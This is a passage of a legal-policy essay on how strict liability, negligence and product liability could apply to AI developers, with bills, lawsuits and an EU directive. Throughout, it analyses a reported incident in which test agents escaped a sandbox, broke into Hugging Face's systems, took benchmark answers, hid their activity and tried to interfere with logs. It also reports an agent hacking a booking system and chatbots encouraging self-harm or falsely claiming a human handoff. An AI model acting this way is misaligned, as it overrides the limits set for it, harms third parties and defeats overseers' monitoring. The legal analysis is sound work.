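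If one patient died because of the breach, Ohm's proposal would give the family a strict liability claim straight away, whereas the ARCH Act would normally require the family to prove negligence or a defect.

### Rhode Island's version

In 2025, Rhode Island Senator Victoria Gu and Representative Lauren Carson sponsored a bill on liability for cases in which an AI system, in Gu's words, "does something harmful that the user never intended" (Rhode Island Legislature, *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI*, 2025). AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* describes the standard in the Senate bill, S 358, as similar to strict liability.

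The Rhode Island Legislature's *H 5224* (2025), apparently the House version, would have let a developer avoid strict liability by proving that its model had met the standard of care that applies to humans who do the same job. The developer could not have argued in its defence that AI systems have no mental states.

This is close to the rule for employers, who generally have to pay when an employee carelessly injures someone at work, however well they trained and supervised that employee. A developer's liability would likewise depend on the model's conduct rather than the developer's own precautions. If a medical model missed a tumour that a competent doctor would also have missed, the developer could use the defence. If any competent doctor would have seen the tumour, the developer could not use it, even if nobody in the industry knew how to prevent the mistake.

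The approach avoids some of the ARCH Act's difficulties. A court would not have to decide whether frontier AI resembles dynamite, and judges already have plenty of experience deciding how a careful doctor or driver behaves. The defence would not protect a developer whose agent broke into a hospital, because no careful human professional would do that. The defence would be harder to apply to work that no human does, such as coordinating a thousand agents at once.

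Gu's colleagues received S 358 on 21 February 2025, and on 18 March a committee recommended holding it for further study, the last action recorded in FastDemocracy's *SB 358* (2025). Legislators introduced a similar bill the next year, the Rhode Island Legislature's *H 8052* (2026). Its definition of a developer includes companies that train a model from scratch or fine-tune an existing one, so it could cover much smaller businesses than the ARCH Act is aimed at.

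## The case for negligence: developers pay only when they were careless

Negligence is the ordinary rule in American tort law, and it already applies to AI developers. In the Lawfare article *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain that developers owe reasonable care to everyone they foreseeably put at risk, whether or not those people are customers. The three would choose regulation over lawsuits if they had to pick one, but they think existing law could already make a careless frontier developer pay.

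### Why fault should matter

Suppose two developers each lose control of an agent that does $10 million of damage. One developer had sealed its test network, brought in outside testers and watched the logs day and night, but the agent found a flaw nobody knew about. The other had left its network open to save a week's work. Both would pay $10 million under strict liability, but only the second would pay under negligence. Negligence seems fairer here, because the first developer could have prevented the harm only by giving up the work.

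Under negligence, the victim of a careful developer's AI bears the loss, despite having done nothing wrong either. People accept this on the roads, and George Fletcher, a legal philosopher, argued in 1972 that it is fair there because drivers expose one another to roughly equal risks. He thought someone who imposes a one-sided risk should pay regardless of fault. A hospital whose computers are put at risk by OpenAI's agents poses no similar risk to OpenAI, so on Fletcher's view the fairness argument for negligence is weaker for AI agents than for cars. The argument is slightly stronger if the hospital uses OpenAI's models, because it then gets something in return for the risk.

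Developers can also learn from negligence trials which precautions they need to take. If a court finds a developer careless for not monitoring its agents, every other developer learns that it needs monitoring. Under strict liability, the court would have no reason to discuss monitoring, since the developer would pay either way. The standard of care can also rise over time, because courts judge a company by what it knew or should have known when it acted. A developer that tested hacking agents on a poorly sealed network in early 2026 could say that few people expected them to get out. That defense would be much weaker for a developer that did the same after that summer's disclosures.

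Developers may learn slowly from negligence cases. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, the vast majority of viable tort claims settle before judgment, and those that reach judgment can take years or even decades. A 2030 ruling on a 2026 sandbox might be of little practical use by then. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that the threat of long litigation can make companies more careful.

Ryan Calo told Axios that negligence can still push AI companies towards stronger testing and controls, much as it has in computer security. He might have in mind cases like one in Pennsylvania, where hackers stole the records of about 62,000 current and former employees of the hospital group UPMC. The employees complained of missing encryption, weak firewalls and poor authentication, which a competent security team would have recognised as gaps. In 2018 the state's highest court held that an employer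 must take reasonable care of employee data it keeps on internet-connected computers, and it did so without a statute declaring data storage abnormally dangerous.

Computer security is a less encouraging precedent for people hurt by bad software. Software makers have mostly avoided paying for security flaws, partly because their contracts disclaim responsibility and partly because courts are reluctant to compensate financial losses. The White House's 2023 cybersecurity strategy called for legislation to change that. Regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission also pressured companies that lost customers' data, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement in security came from negligence suits.

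### What a court would count as reasonable care

Eastland reports that there are few precedents on how careful an AI developer has to be. A court would have to build a standard from several sources of evidence.

**Industry custom** is the usual starting point for judging whether a developer was careless. A developer that skips a precaution all its competitors take will have trouble justifying the omission. But a developer that follows custom can still be negligent. In a 1932 case, *The T.J. Hooper*, two tugs lost their barges in a storm off the New Jersey coast because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most tug owners didn't supply radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held these owners responsible, reasoning that an entire industry may be too slow to adopt an available safeguard.

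Industry custom for AI agents is only beginning to form. The commitments that AI executives signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 include "layers of controls and audits", according to Roll Call, and President Trump called the commitments "morally binding". They could gain some legal force if a plaintiff's lawyer reads them to a jury after a signatory's next incident. A House bill would have NIST, the federal standards agency, write standards for AI agents within a year of enactment. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that the standards would be voluntary for most organisations. Even so, courts often consider voluntary standards when deciding what a careful company would have done.

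Sharma (2025), in *AI’s Hippocratic Oath*, proposes that anyone who builds commercial AI products should need a licence, and that the licensed profession should write technical and ethical standards for each field and police its own members. Courts already rely heavily on professional practice when they judge doctors. AI engineers have no comparable profession, so her proposal would take years to help a plaintiff.

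In the meantime, the safety frameworks that leading developers publish may be more useful. These set out which dangers a company tests for and what it will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. Courts generally admit a company's internal rules as evidence of what it thought was necessary, but don't treat every breach as negligence. If they did, a company with ambitious rules would be worse off in court than one with none, and companies would have a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

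A statute can almost completely settle whether a developer was careful enough, but only if it was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The law covers catastrophes, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, so breaking it would not automatically prove carelessness towards the victim of an ordinary hack. A June 2026 discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would similarly require large frontier developers nationwide to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan.

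Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* describes another federal draft, which would require developers to mitigate reasonably foreseeable harms under a negligence standard. This would make the duty clear, but courts would still have to decide what mitigation is reasonable. Complying with a safety law usually isn't a complete defence, because courts treat compliance as the minimum unless the legislature has decided otherwise.

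**Cost against risk** is the test courts use when custom and statutes don't settle whether a defendant was careless. Judge Hand expressed this test as a formula in a 1947 case about a drifting barge. A defendant who skipped a precaution was careless if *B < P × L*, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of an accident without it and *L* the loss the accident would cause. If the precaution would only reduce the probability, *P* should be the size of the reduction. Juries rarely see the formula, but it expresses what lawyers mean when they ask whether a safeguard was worth the trouble.

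Reasonable care covers more than keeping agents inside a sandbox. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a user who tells a released model to make money, after which the model hacks into bank accounts, and a criminal who builds a computer worm with a model that lacks decent safeguards. They think the developer could plausibly be liable in both cases. The criminal's involvement would protect the developer only if the misuse was unforeseeable, which companies that constantly warn about misuse will struggle to argue. But judges have some freedom in deciding such cases. States have differed widely on whether gun manufacturers should be liable for mass shootings, and AI developers might get equally mixed treatment.

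### The Hugging Face break-in, step by step

Suppose Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence over the July break-in.

*Duty.* OpenAI owed Hugging Face a duty of care only if it put Hugging Face at foreseeable risk. This should be easy to show, because OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to hack and can hardly say that their hacking was unexpected. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues had used a similar example, in which researchers ask a model for a sophisticated worm and it escapes from the test environment.

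To argue that OpenAI did not breach its duty of care, its lawyers could point out that Google, Anthropic and Meta also let models into real systems during tests. If every leading company's test environment leaked, perhaps OpenAI's was no worse than normal for the industry. Hugging Face would cite the tugboat case and ask whether other companies were running anything like 10,000 agents at once, and how long it usually took them to notice a problem.

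The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards before release for models with "High" capability, and during development as well for models at the "Critical" level. The break-in happened during internal testing, so to show a breach of duty, Hugging Face would want to know how OpenAI had rated the models involved. If OpenAI had rated them below Critical, the framework might help OpenAI, as evidence that it had followed its own rules.

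*Breach: statutes.* These probably wouldn't decide the case. SB 53 is aimed at much larger disasters, and the federal hacking statute requires intent.

Hugging Face's best argument is probably that OpenAI breached its duty of care by leaving out a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it prevented. Suppose live monitoring of the test would have cost $200,000, a break-in would cost outsiders $10 million, and monitoring would have cut the chance of one from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. Monitoring would have prevented $400,000 of expected harm, twice its cost, so leaving it out was careless. If it would only have cut the chance to 4 per cent, it would have prevented $100,000 of expected harm, and OpenAI could reasonably have done without it.

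(The figures are invented, and the real ones would be the subject of a long argument between experts.)

OpenAI might argue that monitoring would have achieved little because the agents were hiding what they did and even tried to interfere with logs, as Liu reports. But the concealment went on for days. A jury would be less likely to believe that a monitor could miss 1,200 agents exchanging messages all week than that it could miss one clever agent for an afternoon.

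To prove causation, Hugging Face would have to show that the missing precaution would have prevented or reduced the harm. A sealed network probably would have prevented the break-in. Faster detection would only have limited it, so a claim based on OpenAI's slow response would cover only the harm done after a careful company would have noticed the break-in.

*Damage* could be the hardest element to prove. The agents took benchmark answers, and much of Hugging Face's loss may consist of staff time and investigators' fees. The general duty of care protects people and property, so it may not cover these costs if judges treat them as purely financial. OpenAI could also blame Hugging Face's own security, since most states reduce a plaintiff's damages by its share of the fault. Hugging Face could therefore convince a jury that OpenAI was careless and still recover little. Strict liability would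 not solve this problem without a statute.

### Young customs and private records

Hugging Face is an unusually well-equipped plaintiff. It noticed the break-in, knows a lot about AI and has Senate testimony to work from. A small clinic would find it much harder to prove negligence, because the developer holds most of the evidence.

One way round this is *res ipsa loquitur* (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself"), the legal doctrine behind Anat Lior's example of the self-driving car. It lets a jury infer carelessness if the accident is of a kind that doesn't normally happen without it, and if the evidence sufficiently rules out other explanations, including the plaintiff's own conduct. In a classic English case from 1863, a barrel of flour fell out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, who didn't have to explain how it came to fall. Lior also thinks frontier labs are often best placed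 to bear primary responsibility.

A jury can infer carelessness when a car runs a red light because everyone knows that a competent driver would have stopped. The inference is harder to draw when an AI agent escapes, since the jury would have to believe that agents don't normally escape from careful developers. Gabriel Weil's case for strict liability depends on the belief that they sometimes do. If he is right, a court has less reason to infer carelessness from the escape alone, and victims need strict liability more. Negligence may serve victims fairly well if he is wrong and good containment works, because the inference would then be sound. Nobody yet has the data to tell a jury how often a well-run sandbox fails.

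If a suit survives the early motions to dismiss it, the court can also order the developer to hand over logs, emails and risk assessments. More than a dozen state attorneys general have already asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios. But a plaintiff has to plead a plausible claim before seeing any of these records, and then pay experts to read them. Because the agents tried to interfere with the logs, the records may be wrong even if the company is completely honest, a problem ordinary corporate defendants don't have.

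Legislators could fix part of this problem without abandoning negligence. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from the Office of Rep. Lieu, describes a bill introduced after the break-in that would make companies report certain incidents and preserve forensic records, including model weights and telemetry (the automatic record of what a system did). The records would go to investigators first, but they would still exist when a victim sued. A legislature could go further and make the developer prove that it was careful. The clinic would then need to show only that the developer's agent caused the damage, and a developer with good records could still clear itself.

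That would answer the objection about proof, but not the one about custom. Judges would still have little to compare the developer's conduct with, and some might defer to whatever the industry was doing.

### The September hearing

The Senate hearing of 30 September 2026 was partly a debate about whether existing law is good enough. Josh Hawley chaired it as head of a homeland security subcommittee. He had invited Sam Altman, who declined; OpenAI said the invitation had arrived only the previous Friday. Hawley asked why it shouldn't be "a standard doctrine of American law" that AI companies pay for the damage they cause.

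His other remarks were closer to a fault standard. He called agents a product and said the people who make one "in a reckless kind of way" should be responsible if it crashes a hospital emergency room or shuts down a bank. Roll Call noted that this put him at odds with much of his party and the White House. Fellow Republicans Rick Scott and Joni Ernst were more worried about falling behind China, while Democrats focused on mandatory safety standards and reviews.

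Paul Ohm, who wanted strict liability for the gravest harms, told the senators that victims could already try state negligence and product liability claims, and that laws against unfair or deceptive business practices might apply. In his advice to Congress, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research recommended independent evaluations throughout a model's development, closer monitoring during training and testing, and keeping models' reasoning readable by people. Expert witnesses in a negligence trial would say similar things. If most developers adopted his recommendations, a company that ignored them would find it harder to claim that it had taken reasonable care.

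### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Hawley announced his bill with the Democrat Chris Murphy around the time of the hearing. Roll Call called it "upcoming" early on 1 October, and Graham reported about twelve hours later that the senators had introduced it. Both reports could be right if the senators filed the bill that day. More importantly, the press accounts differ on what the bill would require.

Roll Call describes liability for AI companies that design agents recklessly and for users who deploy them recklessly, with criminal penalties for hacking. Recklessness normally means ignoring a serious risk that one knows about. A Taiwanese news report gives the terms in more detail: 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, says that the AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, as follows:

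- An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
- A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place, and knew or should have known that its agent was able to hack.
- Federal and state attorneys general could prosecute operators and developers, including for attempts and conspiracies.

"Reasonable safeguards" and "should have known" are negligence terms. On this account, developers would face a stricter standard than operators, and a stricter one than the word "reckless" suggests. Stanciuc also describes the test for developers as whether they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. Two of the three descriptions therefore point to negligence, and Hawley's talk of recklessness may just be how he explains the standard to an audience.

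Negligence is a reasonable standard for a civil suit but a severe one for a criminal trial. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison, and criminal law usually reserves prison for people who at least knew they were taking a serious risk.

OpenAI was both the developer and the operator in the Hugging Face affair. It plainly knew that its agents might be able to hack, since it was testing for that, so the developer claim would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable, and a court would have to consider the same evidence as in an ordinary negligence case. The bill could still help Hugging Face on damages. The existing hacking statute counts the cost of responding to a break-in and restoring systems as a loss, so if the bill keeps that definition, the investigators' fees would be recoverable.

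### The CLAIM Act

Stanciuc reports that Lori Trahan's discussion draft, which came a week after the hearing, would make even careful developers pay, so it doesn't use a negligence standard. That fits strict liability but could also fit product liability. The main reason to think Trahan means strict liability proper is that, as Wu reports, the bill aims to help third parties sue, and having to prove a defect in a frontier model would be a considerable obstacle for them.

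Trahan's office also promotes the Great American AI Act, which includes published safety plans and audits. If both drafts became law as written, a developer could follow its plan fully and still have to pay when an agent hurt someone. A defender of the negligence standard would find this unfair. Trahan could reply that the CLAIM Act is meant to cover the harm from accidents that the safety plan fails to prevent.

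In a case like Hugging Face's, the main practical difference between the two bills is that the trial would be longer under Hawley and Murphy's, because the parties would argue about sandboxes, monitoring and what other companies did. Under Trahan's bill, they would argue mainly about whose agents caused the damage and how much there was, and OpenAI and METR have already disclosed enough to make both fairly clear.

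### The LASST lawsuit

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI acknowledges was a serious incident. The case tests existing law, but it tests negligence only indirectly, because the claim rests on California's computer-access statute.

That statute mostly punishes people who *knowingly* access a computer without permission. OpenAI apparently didn't know for nearly a week that its agents were responsible. LASST may therefore have to persuade the court that what the agents knew counts as OpenAI's knowledge, or that OpenAI knew enough when it launched the test. Neither argument has much precedent. A negligence claim would avoid this problem, because it is enough that OpenAI *should* have known.

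The nonprofit may also have to explain why it is entitled to sue. The statute gives a civil claim to the owner or lessee of the computer or data who suffers damage or loss, and Hugging Face is the most obvious candidate.

OpenAI could easily promise to obey the injunction that LASST wants, but it could hardly guarantee that its agents would stay out of other people's systems. California courts generally punish a breach as contempt only if it was wilful. If another group of agents got out by accident, OpenAI's best defence would therefore be that it had tried to stop them, and the court would have to decide how hard it had tried.

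## The case for product liability: developers pay for defective systems

Product liability falls between negligence and strict liability. Having taken care is usually no defence for the maker, but the plaintiff has to prove that the product was defective. Supporters think this suits AI because victims have less need to investigate a company's private decisions, while developers aren't liable for every harm their users suffer. How much it helps victims depends on which test a court uses to identify a defect, and some of the tests are hard to distinguish from negligence.

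### Three kinds of defect

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a crack in one soda bottle out of a million. The bottler has to pay even if its inspections could not have been better, so this part of product liability really is strict. That part may not matter much for AI, because copies of a model are normally identical. A server might load a corrupted file or an old version with weaker safeguards, but that is unusual.

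A plaintiff could also argue that a model has a manufacturing defect if it departs from the documents in which its developer describes how it should behave, for example by hacking a clinic. If courts accepted this, almost every serious failure would count as a manufacturing defect, and whether the developer had taken care would hardly ever matter. The developer would reply that it trained one model and shipped exactly that model, so the complaint is about the design. Under current doctrine, the developer probably has the stronger argument.

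A product has a design defect if its design is too dangerous, even if every unit is made as intended. It has a warning defect if the maker didn't tell users about a risk it knew or should have known about, so warning claims are much like negligence claims in most states.

Most of the difficulty is with design defects, for which American courts have two main tests. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. Under the other, the plaintiff must identify a reasonable alternative design and show that omitting it made the product not reasonably safe.

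States differ on which test they use. California has allowed a version of both since a 1978 case about a construction loader. A plaintiff there can show that the product was less safe than consumers would expect, or that its design caused the injury, in which case the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This helps the families now suing OpenAI, since many of their cases are in San Francisco.

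The choice of test matters most when nobody knows how to build a safer version of the product. A plaintiff who must prove that a safer design was possible then loses, while one who only has to show that the product was less safe than consumers expected could still win. Gabriel Weil's central argument is that some dangers of frontier models have no known fix. In states that require proof of an alternative design, product liability would therefore do little for the victims he has in mind.

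### A chatbot that encourages self-harm

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Their *First Amended Complaint* claims strict liability for defective design and failure to warn, then negligence for the same two failings. Pleading both is sensible while it is unclear which theory a court will accept.

The consumer expectations test looks easier for plaintiffs to meet. Hardly any parent expects a general-purpose assistant to encourage a teenager's suicidal thoughts. The test is easier still to meet when a company offers a bot to protect people. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes a bot intended to help people with eating disorders, which its operators shut down after it told someone with anorexia how to cut calories.

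The consumer expectations test becomes weaker as people hear about more failures and expect less. In a few years, a company could argue that everyone knows chatbots sometimes say terrible things. Courts can limit this argument by asking what consumers are entitled to expect, but then the judge must consider more than what consumers actually think.

The family can point to OpenAI's existing technology as an alternative design. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the suit alleges that the company used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. An existing feature is good evidence because OpenAI can't easily call it impossible. OpenAI could reply that recognising a request for song lyrics is much simpler than recognising a suicidal person over months of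 conversation, and that cutting people off could make things worse for some of them.

The complaint by the parents of Zane Shamblin, who was 23, contains an example that is harder to rebut. According to a summary by the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), the complaint alleges that ChatGPT displayed a message that it was handing him over to a human, but had not connected him to anyone. The alternative design would be a real handoff or no message.

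OpenAI has also argued that Adam Raine violated its terms of use. Metz, reporting for Bloomberg, quotes the family's lawyer as replying that Adam had engaged with ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". Product liability law is fairly favorable to the family here, because makers generally have to design for foreseeable misuse, and they can easily foresee that teenagers will ignore terms of use.

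A plaintiff must show both that the system was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, points out in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* that many factors influence a suicide, so courts will have to consider chatbot suicide cases one at a time.

### An agent that hacks

The Australian who wanted a place in a full fitness class presumably expected his agent to tell him the class was full. If it hacked the booking system instead, it was less safe than an ordinary user would expect. The gym and the person who lost the place were not the agent's users, but most states let bystanders, such as a pedestrian hit by a car with bad brakes, bring product liability claims.

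A judge might still refuse to apply the consumer expectations test. California courts reserve it for products whose safety ordinary people can judge from everyday experience, and few people have much experience of agents that can hack. The gym would then need to compare designs.

Suppose an expert gives two versions of the agent 100,000 booking tasks each. The version on sale completes 90,000 and breaks into a system 50 times. A version that must ask the user before using any login they didn't supply completes 88,000 and breaks in five times. Losing 2,000 bookings to prevent 45 break-ins seems worthwhile, and the gym would have a strong case. If the safer version completed only 30,000 tasks, the developer could argue it was a worse product.

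AI might be better suited to this test than most products, because a model can be run 100,000 times and crashing that many cars to settle a lawsuit is impractical. But an outside expert can usually only send the model prompts, not retrain it or inspect the versions the company rejected. A fix for one behaviour may also cause problems elsewhere, and only the developer is well placed to check.

### Is an AI system a product?

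The argument assumes that an AI system is a product. Courts developed product liability for physical goods and have been reluctant to extend it to words. In a 1991 case, two people needed liver transplants after eating mushrooms they had picked after consulting an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court refused to treat the book's contents as a product, although it suggested that software might be different. A chatbot is software whose output is mostly words, so both sides can cite the case.

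The leading AI ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from May 2025. A Florida mother sued after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot character, died by suicide. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the company argued that software isn't a tangible good and so falls outside strict product liability. Judge Anne Conway let the claim go ahead. She treated the app as a product insofar as the claims arose from its defects, such as missing age checks, and not from ideas or expressions within it.

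Eric Goldman, a law professor, thinks this distinction is nonsensical. He argues in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that nobody can discuss the app's defects without discussing what its characters say. He has a point about chatbots that encourage self-harm, since the harm comes through the conversation. His argument is less persuasive for missing age checks or a false handoff message, which a jury could assess without judging the rest of the conversation.

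*Garcia* was only an early ruling, made when the judge had to assume that the mother's allegations were true. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed it. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, nonetheless describes the ruling as part of a trend in which courts look at a system's design and function instead of whether its maker calls it a service.

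Not all courts have followed that trend. In 2023 a California state court held that social media platforms were not products, but it let young users sue for negligence. A California jury then found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* uses that case to argue for extending product liability to platforms. The verdict could equally support not extending it, since the plaintiff won without product liability.

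Plaintiffs also need to be precise. Dechert, another law firm, describes a 2025 ruling in which a federal magistrate judge dismissed parents' claims against YouTube and TikTok because the parents hadn't clearly identified the product or the defect.

The next important ruling may come from San Francisco, where a court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026, according to The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog run mostly by law professors, gives details of eight in *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In five of those eight, a person died. Three of the five were adults, so age checks would not have helped them.

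Plaintiffs keep filing new suits. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted eight by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in one week of October. Google faces similar claims over its Gemini chatbot, including a suit on behalf of a 13-year-old girl that EdTech Law Center announced in November in *Emma v. Google* (2026).

Google and OpenAI deny that product liability applies to their chatbots. Mealey's' *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026) reports Google's argument that chatbots are unsuited to such claims because their outputs change. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* paraphrases OpenAI as telling a Florida court in October that ChatGPT "can't be considered a product, much less a defective one". By early December, the legal press had reported no ruling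 on whether ChatGPT or Gemini is a product.

### Four ways to write the rule

A legislature can settle in one sentence whether AI is a product or a service. Four texts do so, but they differ a good deal on everything else. Two are American bills: the U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), or AI LEAD Act, and New Jersey's A5607, which Giella (2026) describes in the Newsweek article *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* is a model for states to copy. Only the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) is law.

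| Text | Who can sue | What they must prove, besides harm and causation | Is care a defence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Individuals, classes of individuals, state and federal attorneys general | Careless design, careless warnings, a broken express promise, or an unreasonably dangerous defect | Yes for the first two, no for the others |
| Future of Life Institute model bill | Anyone who can sue under the state's existing product liability law | A defect, under existing tests plus new factors | Not in itself, but it is evidence that the model was not defective |
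| New Jersey A5607 | Injured users | Possibly nothing more | No |
| EU directive | Individuals | A defect, which the court sometimes presumes | No, but a maker can escape liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered |

Senator Dick Durbin sponsored the AI LEAD Act, with Josh Hawley as a cosponsor. The first two claims it would allow are for negligence. The claimant would have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care over the design or the warnings. For warnings, the claimant would also have to prove that the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it. The third claim would cover broken promises, such as a company's promise that its agent would never spend money without permission. Only the fourth is strict product liability, under which a developer pays for a dangerous defect even if it "exercised all possible care". Because the bill combines these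 claims, lawyers have described it as both a duty of care and strict liability.

For its first claim, careless design, the bill requires proof of a reasonable alternative design unless the product's design is "manifestly unreasonable". Oddly, it sets no separate test for the fourth claim, strict liability. The wording of that claim closely follows a 1965 Restatement provision that many courts applied by asking about consumer expectations. A family that can't offer an alternative design could therefore try the strict claim instead. The developer would object that Congress can't have meant the claim without fault to be the easier one to prove.

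The bill suits the chatbot cases much better than the break-ins. Its findings mention teenagers who died after chatbots exploited them, and it presumes that dangers are not obvious to users under 18. It would also apply to past injuries if the victim sued after it became law. Its definition of a claimant includes companies, but its enforcement section lets only attorneys general and individuals sue, so a hospital or Hugging Face might have no claim of its own. The strict liability claim also requires a defect "at the time of sale or distribution", and a model that escapes from an internal test has probably not been sold or distributed.

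The Future of Life Institute's model bill is broader than its ARCH Act. The bill covers any AI model that can work in two areas of human thinking and could, without meaningful human control, cause a single death or severe psychological harm, even if the developer hasn't done a large training run. A small company with a general-purpose companion chatbot could therefore be classed as a frontier developer.

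Under this bill, courts would keep using their state's tests for defects, and would also consider whether a person could realistically have stopped the model in time. A shutdown button that nobody could reach before the damage was done would not count for much. Developers would have to keep test results and logs for six years, and a court could hold missing records against them. The record-keeping rule would help with the access problem in the booking example.

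But under the bill, courts would also ask whether the developer's security and testing were reasonable, which is a question about the company's conduct. A jury in the Hugging Face case would hear much the same evidence about sandboxes and monitoring as in a negligence trial. Unlike in a negligence trial, following the best available practice would not automatically protect OpenAI.

New Jersey's bill goes furthest on care. Chatbot providers, including businesses that only distribute them, would have to make sure that using a chatbot doesn't injure the user, and would be liable even if they had taken all reasonable care. A committee approved it by 5–1–1 on 19 October 2026 and sent it to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, where it was still waiting in mid-November. It would need votes in both chambers and the governor's signature. (A separate New Jersey bill, A5090, would let generative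 AI companies defend themselves by showing reasonable efforts.)

Read literally, A5607 might not require a defect. Someone who burned his hand while following a sound recipe from a chatbot could say that he was injured through using the chatbot. A court would probably avoid that result by reading an ordinary defect requirement into the bill, since its supporters present it as product liability. The bill it is modeled on, the privacy group EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), begins by classifying chatbots as products. A bill with similar wording, the Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Provider Liability Act* (2026), compares its strict liability to "other product liability actions", which would give an Illinois judge some support for the same reading.

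The New Jersey bill is also narrow because the provider owes its duty to users. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) describes two suits over Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Both allege that ChatGPT contributed. Soelberg's estate might have a claim under a duty limited to users, but his mother's would not.

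### How Europe makes proof easier

The EU directive applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains. It expressly covers software, including AI systems, but not free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges must consider, among other things, the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after release.

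Mondaq's *Defective by Design* notes that claimants still have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. The directive makes this easier. Suppose a Belgian family claims that a chatbot drove their daughter to harm herself. If her chat history makes the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its safety tests, with protection for trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume that the chatbot was defective.

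The court must also presume a defect if the chatbot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once a defect is established, the court presumes causation if the harm is typical of that defect. If the technology is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult, the family only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. American plaintiffs can already demand a lot of documents before trial, so the disclosure rule changes more for Europeans than it would for Americans.

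Only individuals can use the presumptions. A company that loses money in a break-in can't claim under the directive, and corrupted data doesn't count if its owner used it for professional purposes. A developer can also escape liability by proving that the most advanced knowledge available at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless the member state has removed that defence. AI companies that have spent years publishing research on how their models misbehave would find this difficult to prove.

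European courts have also had to decide whether wrong information makes a product defective. In 2021 the EU's highest court held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The new directive covers software but not information as such, so lawyers will argue about whether a chatbot's advice counts as software or information.

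### The withdrawn directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to go with the new product rules. It was based on negligence, so victims would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and could sometimes have presumed that a company's carelessness had caused what its AI did. Both businesses and individuals could have brought claims under it. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

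The European Parliament debated that decision on 22 October 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the directive to be brought back. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, for which people hold the manufacturer liable.

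The product directive was already about to do what van Sparrentak's example describes. The withdrawn directive would not have treated AI like a charger, because it required fault. She wanted to add liability for testing and development, which would fill a gap, since the product directive applies only once a system is on the market or in service. Only the Commission can formally propose EU legislation, so supporters would first have to persuade it to try again after it withdrew the last proposal.

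### Critics' replies

NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, objects that the Illinois bill creates "absolute responsibility for uncontrollable harms". It thinks liability should depend on whether the provider was negligent or fraudulent. It also complains that the bill doesn't explain what it means for a provider to cause an injury. That complaint is fair, and would apply to New Jersey's bill too if the wording is the same. It is much weaker against the AI LEAD Act or the EU directive, which require a defect.

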